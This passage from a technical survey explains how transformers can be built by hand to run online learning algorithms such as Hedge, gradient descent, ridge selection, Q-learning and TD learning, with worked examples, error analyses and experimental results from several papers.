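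In Layer 2, another head computes the vote. The prediction query now holds $z_t$, and the query matrix lays out its coefficients so that each one meets the key of the matching expert's prediction. The head scores expert $i$'s prediction at $4\beta + \lambda_{i,t}$ and everything else at 0. In the limit only the predictions keep any weight, and the shared $4\beta$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{4\beta+\lambda_{i,t}}}{\sum_j e^{4\beta+\lambda_{j,t}}} = \frac{w_{i,t}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}}, \qquad w_{i,t} = e^{\lambda_{i,t}}.$$

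The value of a prediction token is 1 if the expert predicted 1 and 0 otherwise, so the head returns exactly $\hat p$. The outcome uses the same two tokens as the predictions and would receive the same $4\beta$, but it comes after the prediction query, so the causal mask hides it.

The inverse temperature $\beta$ therefore only separates prediction tokens from the rest. It does not affect how fast the network learns, because the learning rate $\eta$ is already part of the stored totals.

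### The update

The rest of the round prepares the next state. The MLP in Layer 1 has $n$ neurons, one per expert, and each computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x + e - 1), \qquad \text{ReLU}(v) = \max(0, v).$$

For neuron $i$, $x$ is 1 if the current token is a loss of 0, and $e$ is 1 if the current position is reserved for expert $i$'s loss. The result is 1 only when both are 1, in which case the neuron writes $u_i$ into the buffer at that position. After Layer 1, the buffer at an expert's loss token contains the expert's embedding if the expert was right and is empty if the expert was wrong.

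A second head in Layer 2 gathers these marks. The update query gives all $n$ loss tokens the same score of $4\beta$, so the head averages their buffers, and its output matrix multiplies the average by $\eta n$. With $g_{i,t} = 1$ if expert $i$ was right and 0 otherwise, the result is

$$\eta n \cdot \frac1n \sum_i g_{i,t}\, u_i = \eta \sum_i g_{i,t}\, u_i.$$

The last step takes place outside the layers. A projection removes everything in the update query's final vector except the expert directions, and the network adds what remains to the latent context token:

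$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta \sum_i g_{i,t}\, u_i.$$

The proof is by induction on $t$. Before round 1 the latent context token is zero, so all the weights are correctly 1. Suppose the token's coefficients are the correct log-weights at the start of round $t$. Then the vote is $\hat p$, and it doesn't depend on the outcome because the mask hides the outcome from the prediction query. The write adds $\eta$ to the coefficient of every expert who was right and leaves the others unchanged, so the coefficients are the correct log-weights for round $t+1$.

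The whole network has two layers, three heads and one MLP. This design needs two layers because the state has to reach the prediction query before it can weight the experts, and the MLP has to mark the successes before a head can add them up.

No parameter depends on the number of rounds, so the same network can run indefinitely. But $\eta$ is fixed in the output matrix, so it suits only one horizon. With four experts, $\eta = 0.1$ is close to ideal for 1,000 rounds. After 100,000 rounds, the Hedge bound on the network's regret is 1,264, compared with 263 for a network built for that horizon. With $\eta$ fixed, the bound eventually grows in proportion to $T$, so it doesn't guarantee that a single network of this kind is no-regret. To decrease the rate over time, the network would need the round number to rescale all the stored totals whenever it reads them.

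### Two rounds with three experts

With $\eta = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, every success doubles an expert's weight. After three rounds, expert A has been right three times, B once and C never.

| | A | B | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored log-weight | 2.079 | 0.693 | 0 | |
| Weight | 8 | 2 | 1 | |
| Prediction, round 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8/11 ≈ 0.73 |
| Added after outcome 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | |
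| Stored log-weight | 2.079 | 1.386 | 0.693 | |
| Weight | 8 | 4 | 2 | |
| Prediction, round 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10/14 ≈ 0.71 |

In round 4 the fetching head copies the vector $2.079\,u_A + 0.693\,u_B$ to position 8. The voting head then gives the predictions at positions 3, 5 and 7 scores of $4\beta + 2.079$, $4\beta + 0.693$ and $4\beta$, so they receive 73%, 18% and 9% of the attention. Only A predicted 1, so the output is A's share of the attention, 8/11, and the thresholded decision is 1.

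That turns out to be wrong. The loss tokens at positions 11, 13 and 15 are 1, 0 and 0, so the MLP marks positions 13 and 15. The gathering head averages the three buffers to $\frac13 u_B + \frac13 u_C$, and its output matrix multiplies this by $3 \ln 2$, which adds $0.693\,u_B + 0.693\,u_C$ to the state. The weights are now 8, 4 and 2. Halving A's weight instead would have given 4, 2 and 1, and the same vote in round 5. A still has 57% of the total weight, so the deterministic algorithm would have copied A in round 5 whatever the other two predicted.

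### Softmax at a finite temperature

The proof lets $\beta$ go to infinity, but $\beta$ is finite in any actual network, so every head leaves some attention on the wrong positions. This slightly distorts each vote and adds errors to the stored state.

The distortion of the vote is harmless. Besides the $n$ predictions, the prediction query can see $n+2$ other positions: the latent context token, the $n$ names and itself. They all have a score of 0 and a value of 0, so they pull the vote towards 0. If $x_i$ is expert $i$'s prediction and the state is correct, the head returns

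$$\frac{\sum_i e^{\lambda_i} x_i}{\sum_i e^{\lambda_i} + (n+2)\,e^{-4\beta}}.$$

Log-weights that count successes start at 0 and never decrease, so $\sum_i e^{\lambda_i}$ is at least $n$. The stray positions therefore get at most $3e^{-4\beta}$ of the attention, which is about six billionths at $\beta = 5$.

This is a good reason to count successes rather than losses, since log-weights that count losses would keep falling while the stray scores stayed at 0. With $\beta = 5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, an expert with 200 losses would score $20 - 20 = 0$, the same as a stray token. After every expert had lost a few hundred more times, the output would be close to 0 even if they all predicted 1.

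Leakage into the state is more serious because it compounds. In Layer 1, the update query and the loss tokens should attend only to themselves, but each puts about $e^{-\beta}$ of its attention on position 1 and picks up a trace of the old state. The write adds these traces to the state again. The recurrence that Anand and colleagues derive has the form

$$\lambda_{i,t+1} = U\lambda_{i,t} + V g_{i,t},$$

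where $V$ is very close to $\eta$ and, for large $\beta$, $U \approx 1 + (1+\eta n)\,e^{-\beta}$. The 1 in the bracket comes from the update query's own trace, and the $\eta n$ from the traces that the gathering head collects from the loss tokens.

The old totals thus grow by a fixed percentage each round. With four experts, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, the growth is about 0.8% per round. By round 500, a success in round 1 counts 65 times as much as one in round 499, and an expert who had been right every time would have a log-weight 15 times too large. The network would therefore weight early results far too heavily and adjust very slowly to new ones. At $\beta = 10$, the success in round 1 counts only 3% more than the latest one. At $\beta = 50$, the difference is about $10^{-19}$, too small to register in double-precision arithmetic.

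If an error in the state shifts each log-weight by at most $\delta$, the softmax weights change by at most $\delta$ in total, by a lemma in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*. At most half of that total can move between experts who predict 0 and experts who predict 1, so the vote changes by at most $\delta/2$. Anand and colleagues use a bound of this kind to show that, for any chosen $\varepsilon$, some finite $\beta$ keeps the vote within $\varepsilon$ of the true one for $T$ rounds. The required $\beta$ grows only like $\log(\eta n T/\varepsilon)$.

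They also ran the network, with four experts whose accuracies they drew at random between 0.3 and 0.9. Over 500 rounds with $\eta = 0.1$, its vote differed from the algorithm's by at most $1.5 \times 10^{-12}$ for every $\beta$ from 50 upwards. The stored weights were identical in floating-point arithmetic, and the decisions agreed in every round. The result was the same over 3,000 rounds with $\eta = 0.5$. The remaining difference in the votes is presumably rounding error, since adding a small log-weight to a large $4\beta$ loses the log-weight's last digits. The proof already implies close agreement, but the run confirms that the matrices contain no mistakes.

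### Noise, rounding and overlapping embeddings

The tests that relax the assumptions are more informative. Anand and colleagues added random noise to the vectors after every attention and MLP step and recorded the largest error in the vote over 500 rounds, averaged over 20 runs. At $\beta = 50$, the error was 0.0034 for noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$, 0.034 for $10^{-4}$ and 0.31 for $10^{-3}$. An error of 0.31 in a probability is large, but it comes from the worst of 500 rounds, and the thresholded decisions still agreed at least 97.5% of the time.

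Sharp attention causes much of this sensitivity. At $\beta = 50$, the voting head multiplies part of each prediction's key by 200. Noise of 0.001 in that part moves the expert's score by 0.2, which changes its weight by about 22%. A larger $\beta$ amplifies noise more, so the best $\beta$ is just large enough to make the leakage negligible, which over 500 rounds is somewhere between 10 and 50.

The design also assumes exact arithmetic, and the stored totals grow without limit. Suppose a network kept them in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning. Between 32 and 64, its numbers are 0.25 apart, so adding 0.1 to 32 gives 32 again. With $\eta = 0.1$, an expert's total would get stuck there after fewer than 300 correct predictions. Bad experts would eventually reach 32 too, and the weighted vote would become a simple majority. Rounding up or down at random, with the right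 probabilities, avoids this because the increments are then correct on average. Anand and colleagues needed such rounding when they compressed the state of a trained network.

Real embeddings are rarely orthonormal, so one test replaced the orthonormal vectors with random ones of length 1. The outcome depended on how the network reads a coefficient. With a tied read-out, it takes the dot product of the state with the expert's embedding. If two experts' embeddings have a dot product of 0.1 and their coefficients are 2 and 1, the network reads 2.1 and 1.2. These errors go back into the state every round and build up. Even in 16,384 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a dot product below 0.01, the error in the vote was 0.61.

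A dual read-out gives every embedding a companion vector whose dot product is 1 with that embedding and 0 with all the others. With this read-out, the network was exact in 16 or more dimensions, and noise did no more harm than before once the dimension was moderately larger than the vocabulary. Letting the identity and buffer blocks overlap had similar effects. The dual read-out stayed exact up to a cosine of 0.5 between directions in different blocks, and with noise of $10^{-4}$ the error rose only from 0.034 to 0.039. With the tied read-out, errors built up even at a cosine of 0.01.

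Anand and colleagues conclude that assuming orthonormal embeddings and separate buffers loses no generality as long as the embeddings are linearly independent. This is correct as a claim about what a transformer can represent, because the dual read-out only changes coordinates. But a network that packs more features into a vector than the vector has dimensions cannot have linearly independent embeddings, so it has no dual read-out. The failure of the tied read-out also suggests that even small errors in a learned read-out could ruin a long run, unless the network also learned to correct them.

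### What the design takes for granted

The most important simplification may be leaving out LayerNorm, the step most transformers use to rescale each vector to a standard length. The algorithm depends on the length of the state vector. Suppose two experts are right in 80% and 70% of rounds. Their totals grow in the ratio 8 to 7, so the state vector gets longer while pointing in nearly the same direction. If the network rescaled it to length 1 before reading it, the coefficients would settle at about 0.75 and 0.66, and the gap between them would stop growing. LayerNorm would therefore bring back the problem of averages and sums in another form. Zhu and colleagues do include a rescaling step, but their graph search depends mainly on which nodes are in the mixture, and rescaling doesn't change that.

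One possible workaround is to put a large constant in an unused direction, which would keep the vector's total length nearly fixed until the totals became comparable to the constant. The small networks that Anand and colleagues train on the same task have LayerNorm, so it evidently doesn't prevent a network from following experts, though the proof doesn't cover those networks.

The experts' predictions also have to appear in the same order every day. The matrices identify expert B by the position of its prediction, and no head reads the name tokens. If the order changed one day, the network would give A's weight to whichever expert's prediction was in A's usual position. A head that copies each name onto the token after it should fix this, and Anand and colleagues use heads of that kind in a related construction for Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

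The outcome token is idle too, because the losses arrive as ready-made tokens. Something outside the network has already compared each prediction with the outcome, which is part of the job a language model would have to do for itself. It is a small part, though. For a prediction $x$ and an outcome $y$, both 0 or 1,

$$\text{ReLU}(x+y-1) + \text{ReLU}(1-x-y)$$

equals 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise, so two neurons per expert would be enough once a head had brought $x$ and $y$ to the same position. Nor do the losses have to be binary. If a loss token carried a fraction $\ell$ between 0 and 1 and entered the MLP as $x = 1-\ell$, the existing neuron would pass $1-\ell$ on unchanged, and the network would keep Hedge's weights.

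### How much state the algorithm needs

The single latent context token has a coefficient for every expert, so its size grows with the number of experts. With 1,000 experts, the vectors in this network have 6,016 entries. Two thirds of those entries encode positions, and a more compact scheme could probably eliminate most of them.

The state's growth with the number of experts, $n$, is harder to avoid. *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (2022) proves that any algorithm with an average regret of $\delta$ per round over $T$ rounds needs memory of at least order $n/(\delta^2 T)$. Multiplicative weights achieves an average regret of order $\sqrt{(\ln n)/T}$, for which the bound is of order $n/\ln n$. No encoding can therefore match this regret with a state much smaller than the number of experts.

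Algorithms with a smaller state exist, but their regret is higher. *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* (2023) gives an algorithm with memory $n^\delta$ and regret of about $T^{1/(1+\delta)}$, where $\delta$ now sets the trade-off. According to *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026), later work achieved regret of about $\sqrt{nT}$ with memory that grows only as a power of $\log n$. For 10,000 experts and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 1,000 with memory proportional to $n$, 10,000 with memory of $\sqrt n = 100$, and 100,000 with logarithmic memory. A narrow transformer with many experts would have to run one of these other algorithms or run multiplicative weights inexactly.

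These are worst-case results, and ordinary data can be much easier to handle. Storing the exact state for four experts over 1,000 rounds takes about 30 bits, since only the differences between the totals matter. Anand and colleagues also designed a version that records how many losses each expert is behind the leader and stops counting at seven. It uses 12 bits, and its regret after 1,000 rounds on their random sequences was 4.8, compared with 4.9 for ordinary multiplicative weights.

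### Carrying a total or rereading the record

The additive write is the part of the design that a standard transformer cannot imitate. Within one pass, information flows only from lower layers to higher ones, and no later token can change the vector at position 1. *Transformers as Game Players* (2024) gives an older construction that works within this limit by running multiplicative weights across its layers, with one block of layers for each update and $G$ copies of the block for $G$ updates. This suits a network that can do all its updates before it answers. But in the expert advice problem a new outcome arrives every round, so a network that used one block per round would need 1,000 blocks for 1,000 rounds.

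Recomputing the experts' records from the whole history requires no change to the architecture, but it takes far more computation. With four experts, a round has 20 tokens. A head that attends only to the current round compares 210 pairs of positions per round, or 210,000 over 1,000 rounds. If all 1,000 rounds stay in the input and each token can attend to every earlier one, the head compares about 200 million pairs among 20,000 tokens. The total computation grows with $T^2$ instead of $T$. The memory for stored keys and values also grows with every round, while the latent context token always has the same number of entries.

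Rereading has advantages that a count of operations doesn't measure. A network that starts from the raw record in every round makes a new error each time, so its errors don't compound as the leakage does here. It can also change which past rounds it counts. If the best expert changes in round 600, the network can still use the record to find who has been right since then. The totals in $z_t$ merge those rounds with the earlier ones, and no later computation on $z_t$ alone can separate them.

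Several research groups are now adding recurrence to language models for other reasons. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a model that feeds its hidden state into the computation of the next token. It can also insert continuous "thought" positions between words, with very few extra parameters. The main drawback is likely to be in training, because a network with a latent context token has to process the rounds in order, whereas an ordinary transformer can process all positions in a training text at once.

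## Other hand-built algorithms, and choosing between algorithms in context

Researchers have also built transformers by hand for regression, classification and reinforcement learning. As with weighted majority, they match a head's scores and values to the terms of an algorithm's update rule. Softmax makes this easy for some algorithms and impossible for others, at least with one head.

### A step of gradient descent

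Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and the model to fit is $y = Wx$. Gradient descent lowers the squared error by repeated small changes to $W$. From a starting matrix $W_0$, with learning rate $\eta$, one step changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

A transformer has no $W$ that it could change while reading a prompt. But for a new input $x$, the step only matters through the change in the prediction,

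$$\Delta W x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x),$$

and this is a sum of values weighted by raw scores. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, used this to show that one linear attention head can perform the step exactly. Each token stacks an input on top of its label, and the matrices are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\quad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I,$$

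where $P$ multiplies the head's output. The query token starts as $(x, -W_0x)$. The head adds $-\Delta W x$ to its lower part, and multiplying the result by −1 gives the new prediction $(W_0 + \Delta W)x$.

The examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2) lie on the line $y = 2x$. With $W_0 = 0$, $\eta = 0.3$ and the query $x = 3$, the scores are 3, 6 and −3, and the values are −2, −4 and 2. Their weighted sum is −36, which $P$ scales to −3.6, and reversing the sign gives a prediction of 3.6. One step of ordinary gradient descent moves $W$ from 0 to 1.2 and gives the same prediction.

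The head also changes the labels in the example tokens to 0.8, 1.6 and −0.8, the errors that remain after the first step. A second identical layer uses these errors to raise the prediction to 5.04, and a third raises it to 5.62. The right answer is 6, and each layer removes 60% of the remaining error.

This requires every token to hold both an input and its label. If they arrive as separate tokens, one extra attention layer can first copy each label and its input into the same token. Only the examples supply keys and values, because including the query's own entry would disturb later steps.

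*Transformers as Statisticians*, by Bai, Chen and colleagues, extends the idea from squared error to a broad class of convex losses. Its construction uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides by the number of items. A network with $L+1$ layers approximates $L$ steps of gradient descent, and the error grows only linearly with $L$. The network can therefore fit logistic regression, the Lasso (which favours models with few nonzero coefficients) and ridge regression (which penalises large coefficients).

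Ridge regression needs at most three heads per layer and about $2\kappa \ln(B/2\varepsilon)$ layers, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, $B$ bounds the size of the predictions, and $\kappa$ is large when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. For $\kappa = 10$ and $\varepsilon = B/2000$, the formula gives about 140 layers, compared with 61 in DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The number of layers grows modestly by the standards of theory, but a real model would need a faster method than plain gradient descent for data like these.

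### What softmax changes

If softmax replaces the raw scores in the example above, the three labels get weights of 0.047, 0.953 and 0.0001, and their weighted average is 3.9. This average can't exceed 4, the largest label, unless a later matrix rescales it. Softmax also practically ignores the example at −1, even though it is as informative about the slope as the example at 1. Linear attention uses that example's negative score to reverse the sign of its label.

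Softmax suits classification better. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, write each class label $y_i$ as a vector with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. Starting from zero, one gradient step on the usual classification loss gives the classes the scores $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$, which linear attention computes exactly. Replacing the dot product with a Gaussian kernel gives a step of kernel gradient descent, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. For inputs of length 1, softmax attention computes

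$$c\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{x_i\cdot x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot x/\sigma^2}},$$

the same kernel step apart from the denominator. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the denominator as a learning rate that adapts to the context and falls when many examples lie near the query. Suppose the only examples near the query belong to one class. Without the denominator, that class would score ten times higher with 20 such neighbours than with two. With it, the score is close to $c$ in both cases. In their experiments softmax attention outperformed linear attention on a difficult synthetic task, and both the kernel and the adaptive rate contributed.

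The formula is also kernel regression on the class labels, multiplied by $c$. For a single softmax layer, gradient descent and kernel regression therefore describe the same calculation, so no test of the layer's predictions could distinguish them. They differ only from the second step on, when the gradient descent update depends on the current errors.

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found a case in which softmax gives every step exactly. With labels of +1 and −1, let $z_i = y_i x_i$. A classifier $\theta$ gets example $i$ right when its margin $\theta\cdot z_i$ is positive. They use the exponential loss $\mathcal L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}$, a close relative of the usual logistic loss. Dividing the downhill gradient by the loss gives

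$$-\frac{\nabla \mathcal L(\theta)}{\mathcal L(\theta)} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}\,z_i}{\sum_j e^{-\theta\cdot z_j}}.$$

The right-hand side is a softmax head with scores $-\theta\cdot z_i$ and values $z_i$. Each layer therefore needs only one head to perform a step of *normalized* gradient descent exactly. If three examples have margins of 2, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71, so the misclassified example has the most influence. After $L$ layers with step size $\alpha$, the direction of $\theta$ is within order $\ln n/(\alpha L)$ of the classifier with the widest margin. Zhang and Cao calculate that the ReLU construction of Bai and colleagues needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ heads per layer to approximate ordinary gradient descent to within $\varepsilon$ on this kind of problem.

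This is also multiplicative weights. If $\theta$ starts at zero and $g_k$ is the head's output in layer $k$, then $\theta = \alpha\sum_k g_k$, and example $i$ has a weight proportional to

$$e^{-\alpha\sum_k g_k\cdot z_i}.$$

The examples act as the experts, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and an example's "loss" in each layer is the amount by which that layer improved its margin. Examples that already have a large margin lose weight. Freund and Schapire used Hedge in much the same way for boosting, which concentrates on the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Here the losses accumulate over layers within one prompt, whereas in the weighted majority network they accumulate over rounds.

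### Running several algorithms and picking one

The right algorithm often depends on the prompt. For instance, noisier labels require a stronger ridge penalty. In one standard model with 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the best penalty is 0.01 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.25 when it is 0.5, but the network isn't told which noise level applies.

Bai and colleagues give two ways to choose between algorithms. In the first, the network splits the examples into a training part and a validation part. It runs $K$ algorithms side by side on the training part to get predictors $f_1, \dots, f_K$. Three more layers then compute each predictor's average loss $\hat L_k$ on the validation part. The output is a weighted average of the predictors whose validation loss is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the lowest.

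If $L(f)$ is the expected loss on new data and is convex, the combined predictor $\hat f$ satisfies

$$L(\hat f) \le \min_k L(f_k) + 2\max_k |\hat L_k - L(f_k)| + \tau.$$

Bai and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from this bound, but it is needed. If two predictors have expected losses of 0 and 1 but validation losses of 0.51 and 0.49, a small $\tau$ selects the second, and the excess loss is 1. The middle term is small when the validation part is large and its examples are independent draws from the same source as the query.

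For data with $K$ possible noise levels, the Bayes predictor is a mixture of $K$ ridge regressions, with complicated weights that depend on the data. Bai and colleagues avoid computing these weights by using validation to select one of the regressions. They prove that this comes within order $(\ln K/N)^{1/3}$ of the lowest possible risk when the number of examples $N$ and the dimension are large. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.11 for four noise levels and 1,000 examples, but 0.41 for 20 examples, so it is weak for short prompts.

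The other method tests the data before running any algorithm. To choose between regression and classification, the network only has to check whether all the labels are 0 or 1. One attention layer with six heads can compute the fraction of labels that are 0 or 1. The network then uses the logistic prediction if all of them are, and the least-squares prediction otherwise. This method doesn't require setting aside examples for validation, but the designer has to know in advance which feature of the data to test.

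They also trained 12-layer transformers on mixtures of tasks. A single network came close to the best possible risk at both noise levels, while networks trained on one level did poorly on the other. So the network trained on the mixture adapts to the noise level. It might do this by holding back examples for validation, but a network that approximated the Bayes mixture would give similar predictions.

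### Selection compared with exponential weights

The $K$ algorithms are effectively experts, and Hedge would weight them by their total losses. Suppose three algorithms have the average validation losses below, with $\tau = 0.05$ for selection and $\eta = 1$ for Hedge.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Selection | some weight | some weight | 0 |
| Exponential weights, 20 examples | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
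| Exponential weights, 2,000 examples | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Bai and colleagues' construction selects among algorithms. It cuts off C abruptly, but it never distinguishes A from B, however much data there is, as long as their average losses stay the same. Exponential weights depend on total losses, so they favor the best algorithm weakly after 20 examples and strongly after 2,000.

For a single prediction from independent examples, this difference changes the loss by at most $\tau$, which the designer can make small. The difference matters more if the network has to predict round after round. With a fixed $\tau$, the network might keep giving B half the weight and lose about 0.01 more than A in each round, so its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. With $\tau = 0$, the network would be follow-the-leader, which, unlike Hedge, fails on the alternating sequence.

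Exponential weighting does even better when the loss is squared error and all labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1. At $\eta = \frac12$, the function $e^{-\eta(p-y)^2}$ is concave in the prediction $p$. If $\hat p$ is the weighted average prediction and $W_t$ is again the sum of the weights, then

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \le e^{-\eta(\hat p - y)^2}.$$

The proof of Hedge's regret bound then works without the $\eta T/8$ term, so the regret is at most $2\ln K$. For ten algorithms, that is about 4.6, regardless of the number of rounds. Each algorithm can also refit on all past examples before every prediction, so the network doesn't need a separate validation part.

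The voting head of the weighted majority network could weight algorithms instead of experts in this way, but it would again need running totals.

### Bandits and Q-learning

A gambler at a row of slot machines sees only the payout of the machine they play, so they have to play the others to learn about them. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analyse how a transformer could learn a strategy for such problems by imitation. One algorithm produces records of play, an expert names an action for each step, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the record so far. If some setting of the parameters can represent the expert's average behaviour given that record, then with enough data the trained network imitates it.

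Averaging matters when the expert has information that the network lacks. Suppose the expert always picks the better of two machines and, given the record, the first machine has a 70% chance of being the better one. The network plays the first machine 70% of the time. This is Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm with low regret, and it explores even though the expert never does. If the expert is a bandit algorithm that uses only the record, the network copies it. The imitation is less reliable when the expert behaves very differently from the algorithm that produced the records, because the training data then contain few of the situations that the expert's choices lead to.

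Lin and colleagues also construct ReLU-attention transformers that approximate three such algorithms:

- LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated reward and picks the highest total. The estimates come from ridge regression, for which they use an accelerated form of gradient descent that needs fewer layers.
- Thompson sampling has to draw random parameters with the right spread, so the network also computes the square root of a matrix.
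- UCB-VI extends the uncertainty bonus to problems in which actions change the situation.

Q-learning is another algorithm for problems of the last kind. It keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big),$$

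where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and the discount $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count less. Anand and colleagues build a two-layer transformer for this update, with one latent context token per action. Each token is a sum of state embeddings, and the coefficients are that action's column of the table.

The first layer fetches the columns and looks up the relevant entries. An entry $x$ has to pass through only if a selector $e$ is 1, and two neurons compute the product exactly:

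$$ex = \text{ReLU}\big(x - C(1-e)\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(-x - C(1-e)\big),$$

as long as $|x| \le C$. When $e$ is 0, both terms vanish. In the second layer, a softmax head takes the maximum. Its values are the estimates $Q(s',a')$, and its scores are the same numbers multiplied by a large $\beta$. An MLP then assembles the update, and the network adds it to the token of the action taken.

Near-hard attention is essential here. Suppose the three estimates for $s'$ are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The head returns 0.77 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.976 at $\beta = 10$, and reaches 1 only in the limit as $\beta \to \infty$. Q-learning feeds its estimates back into later updates, so these errors add up. If every maximum came out 0.024 too low and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimates would settle about 0.22 too low. In weighted majority, by contrast, the soft average is what the algorithm is meant to compute. Exploration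 can still be random, but Anand and colleagues note that it then needs a head or sampling step separate from the one that computes the maximum.

Anand and colleagues also trained a four-layer network with latent context tokens to predict the choices of a Q-learning teacher. It agreed with the teacher on 87% of steps, compared with 46% for a version whose context could hold only ordinary vocabulary tokens. When the latent-token network chose its own actions, with some random exploration, it earned 44% of the best possible return, compared with 55% for Q-learning and 29% for random play. The network learned much of the teacher's behaviour but, unlike the construction, did not match Q-learning at every step.

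### Temporal differences with softmax and linear attention

The bracket in the Q-learning update is a temporal-difference error, the gap between an old estimate and a newer one based on the latest reward. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses such errors to estimate how good each state is under a fixed policy. Earlier constructions for it used linear attention. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, built one with softmax. Each layer updates the estimate $v(s)$ for every state in the prompt:

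$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \sum_k \delta_k\,K(s_k, s),$$

where $\delta_k$ is the TD error of the $k$-th recorded step and $K(s_k, s)$ is a softmax weight that is larger when the state $s_k$ resembles $s$. A second head shifts the new estimates by one position, so that the next layer can compare each state with its successor.

Similar states share their errors, which can spoil the estimates. Xie and colleagues prove convergence if more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of each state's attention goes to its own visits, which is 95% for $\gamma = 0.9$. At that value of $\gamma$, their bound on the part of the error that depth can remove falls by less than 5% per layer, so a tenfold reduction would take at least 45 layers. The remaining error shrinks only with a longer record. They also prove that their parameters minimise a pretraining loss in the limit of long records and deep networks, though other parameters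 may too.

In a direct comparison, softmax did much worse. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, studied SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but uses the value of the next action actually taken instead of the maximum. The estimates are $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ describes a state and an action. One update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\,\phi_i.$$

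They showed that a single linear attention head can perform the SARSA update exactly, with $\delta_i$ as the score and $\alpha\phi_i$ as the value. They then trained several kinds of single attention layer to imitate this update on random decision problems. The table shows the average return on 100 new problems after 100 updates in context. SARSA itself scored 0.403.

| Attention layer | 100 training problems | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
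|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.290 | 0.387 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| ReLU, 1 head | 0.112 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| ReLU, 2 heads | 0.055 | 0.200 | 0.273 | 0.402 |
| Softmax, 1 head | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.110 |
| Softmax, 2 heads | 0.104 | 0.114 | 0.139 | 0.136 |

Liang and Lai explain the pattern by what each layer can represent. Two ReLU heads can reproduce linear attention because $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$, but a single ReLU head cannot. A softmax head can't represent the update exactly, and approximating it takes more heads.

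Softmax weights are always positive, so they can't represent negative TD errors. Once the estimates are right and every $\delta_i$ is zero, the update should also stop, but softmax would give all the steps equal weight and keep adding the average $\phi$ to $w$. Subtracting a second softmax head cancels that drift, but for small scores it also removes nearly all of the average TD error, so $w$ would barely change if every estimate were too low by the same amount.

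So the result applies to one layer and one way of arranging the prompt. Liang and Lai store only $w$, in the query's column, so the TD errors are computed as scores. Xie and colleagues store an estimate for each state, so the TD errors can be values, which may have any sign, while the softmax weights measure similarity. Softmax attention can therefore implement TD learning when the TD errors are in the values.

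Even when the architecture cannot represent the teacher's algorithm, training may find a similar one. Zhang and Cao trained a softmax layer to imitate one step of plain gradient descent on the exponential loss. They prove that the layer instead converges to the normalized version, which it can represent. In their training data, the loss at the starting point is nearly the same for every prompt, so dividing by that loss and raising the step size to compensate gives almost the same result as the plain step.

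For linear attention, Liang and Lai prove that training converges to their SARSA construction if it starts close enough. In their experiments, training from small random values also reached it.

### Programs in the prompt

These constructions differ in how much of the algorithm the prompt already contains. Liang and Lai also built a head for actor-critic learning, which improves a policy alongside its value estimates. The policy update needs a quantity that depends on all the actions available at each step, which is calculated outside the network and included in the prompt. When they supplied only the features of the chosen action, the trained network's return levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the full prompt. Tripling the training made almost no difference.

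Hu and colleagues took this much further. As Xie and colleagues describe their result, a two-layer softmax module with fixed weights can emulate different algorithms, depending on which one the prompt encodes. A simple example of how a prompt can change the algorithm is a kernel-regression head with a fixed $w = 1$. Multiplying every input in the prompt by 10 makes the scores a hundred times larger. For the earlier pair of examples at squared distances of 0.25 and 0.5, the closer one's weight rises from 53% to over 99.999%, so the same head switches from a nearly plain average to nearest-neighbour prediction.

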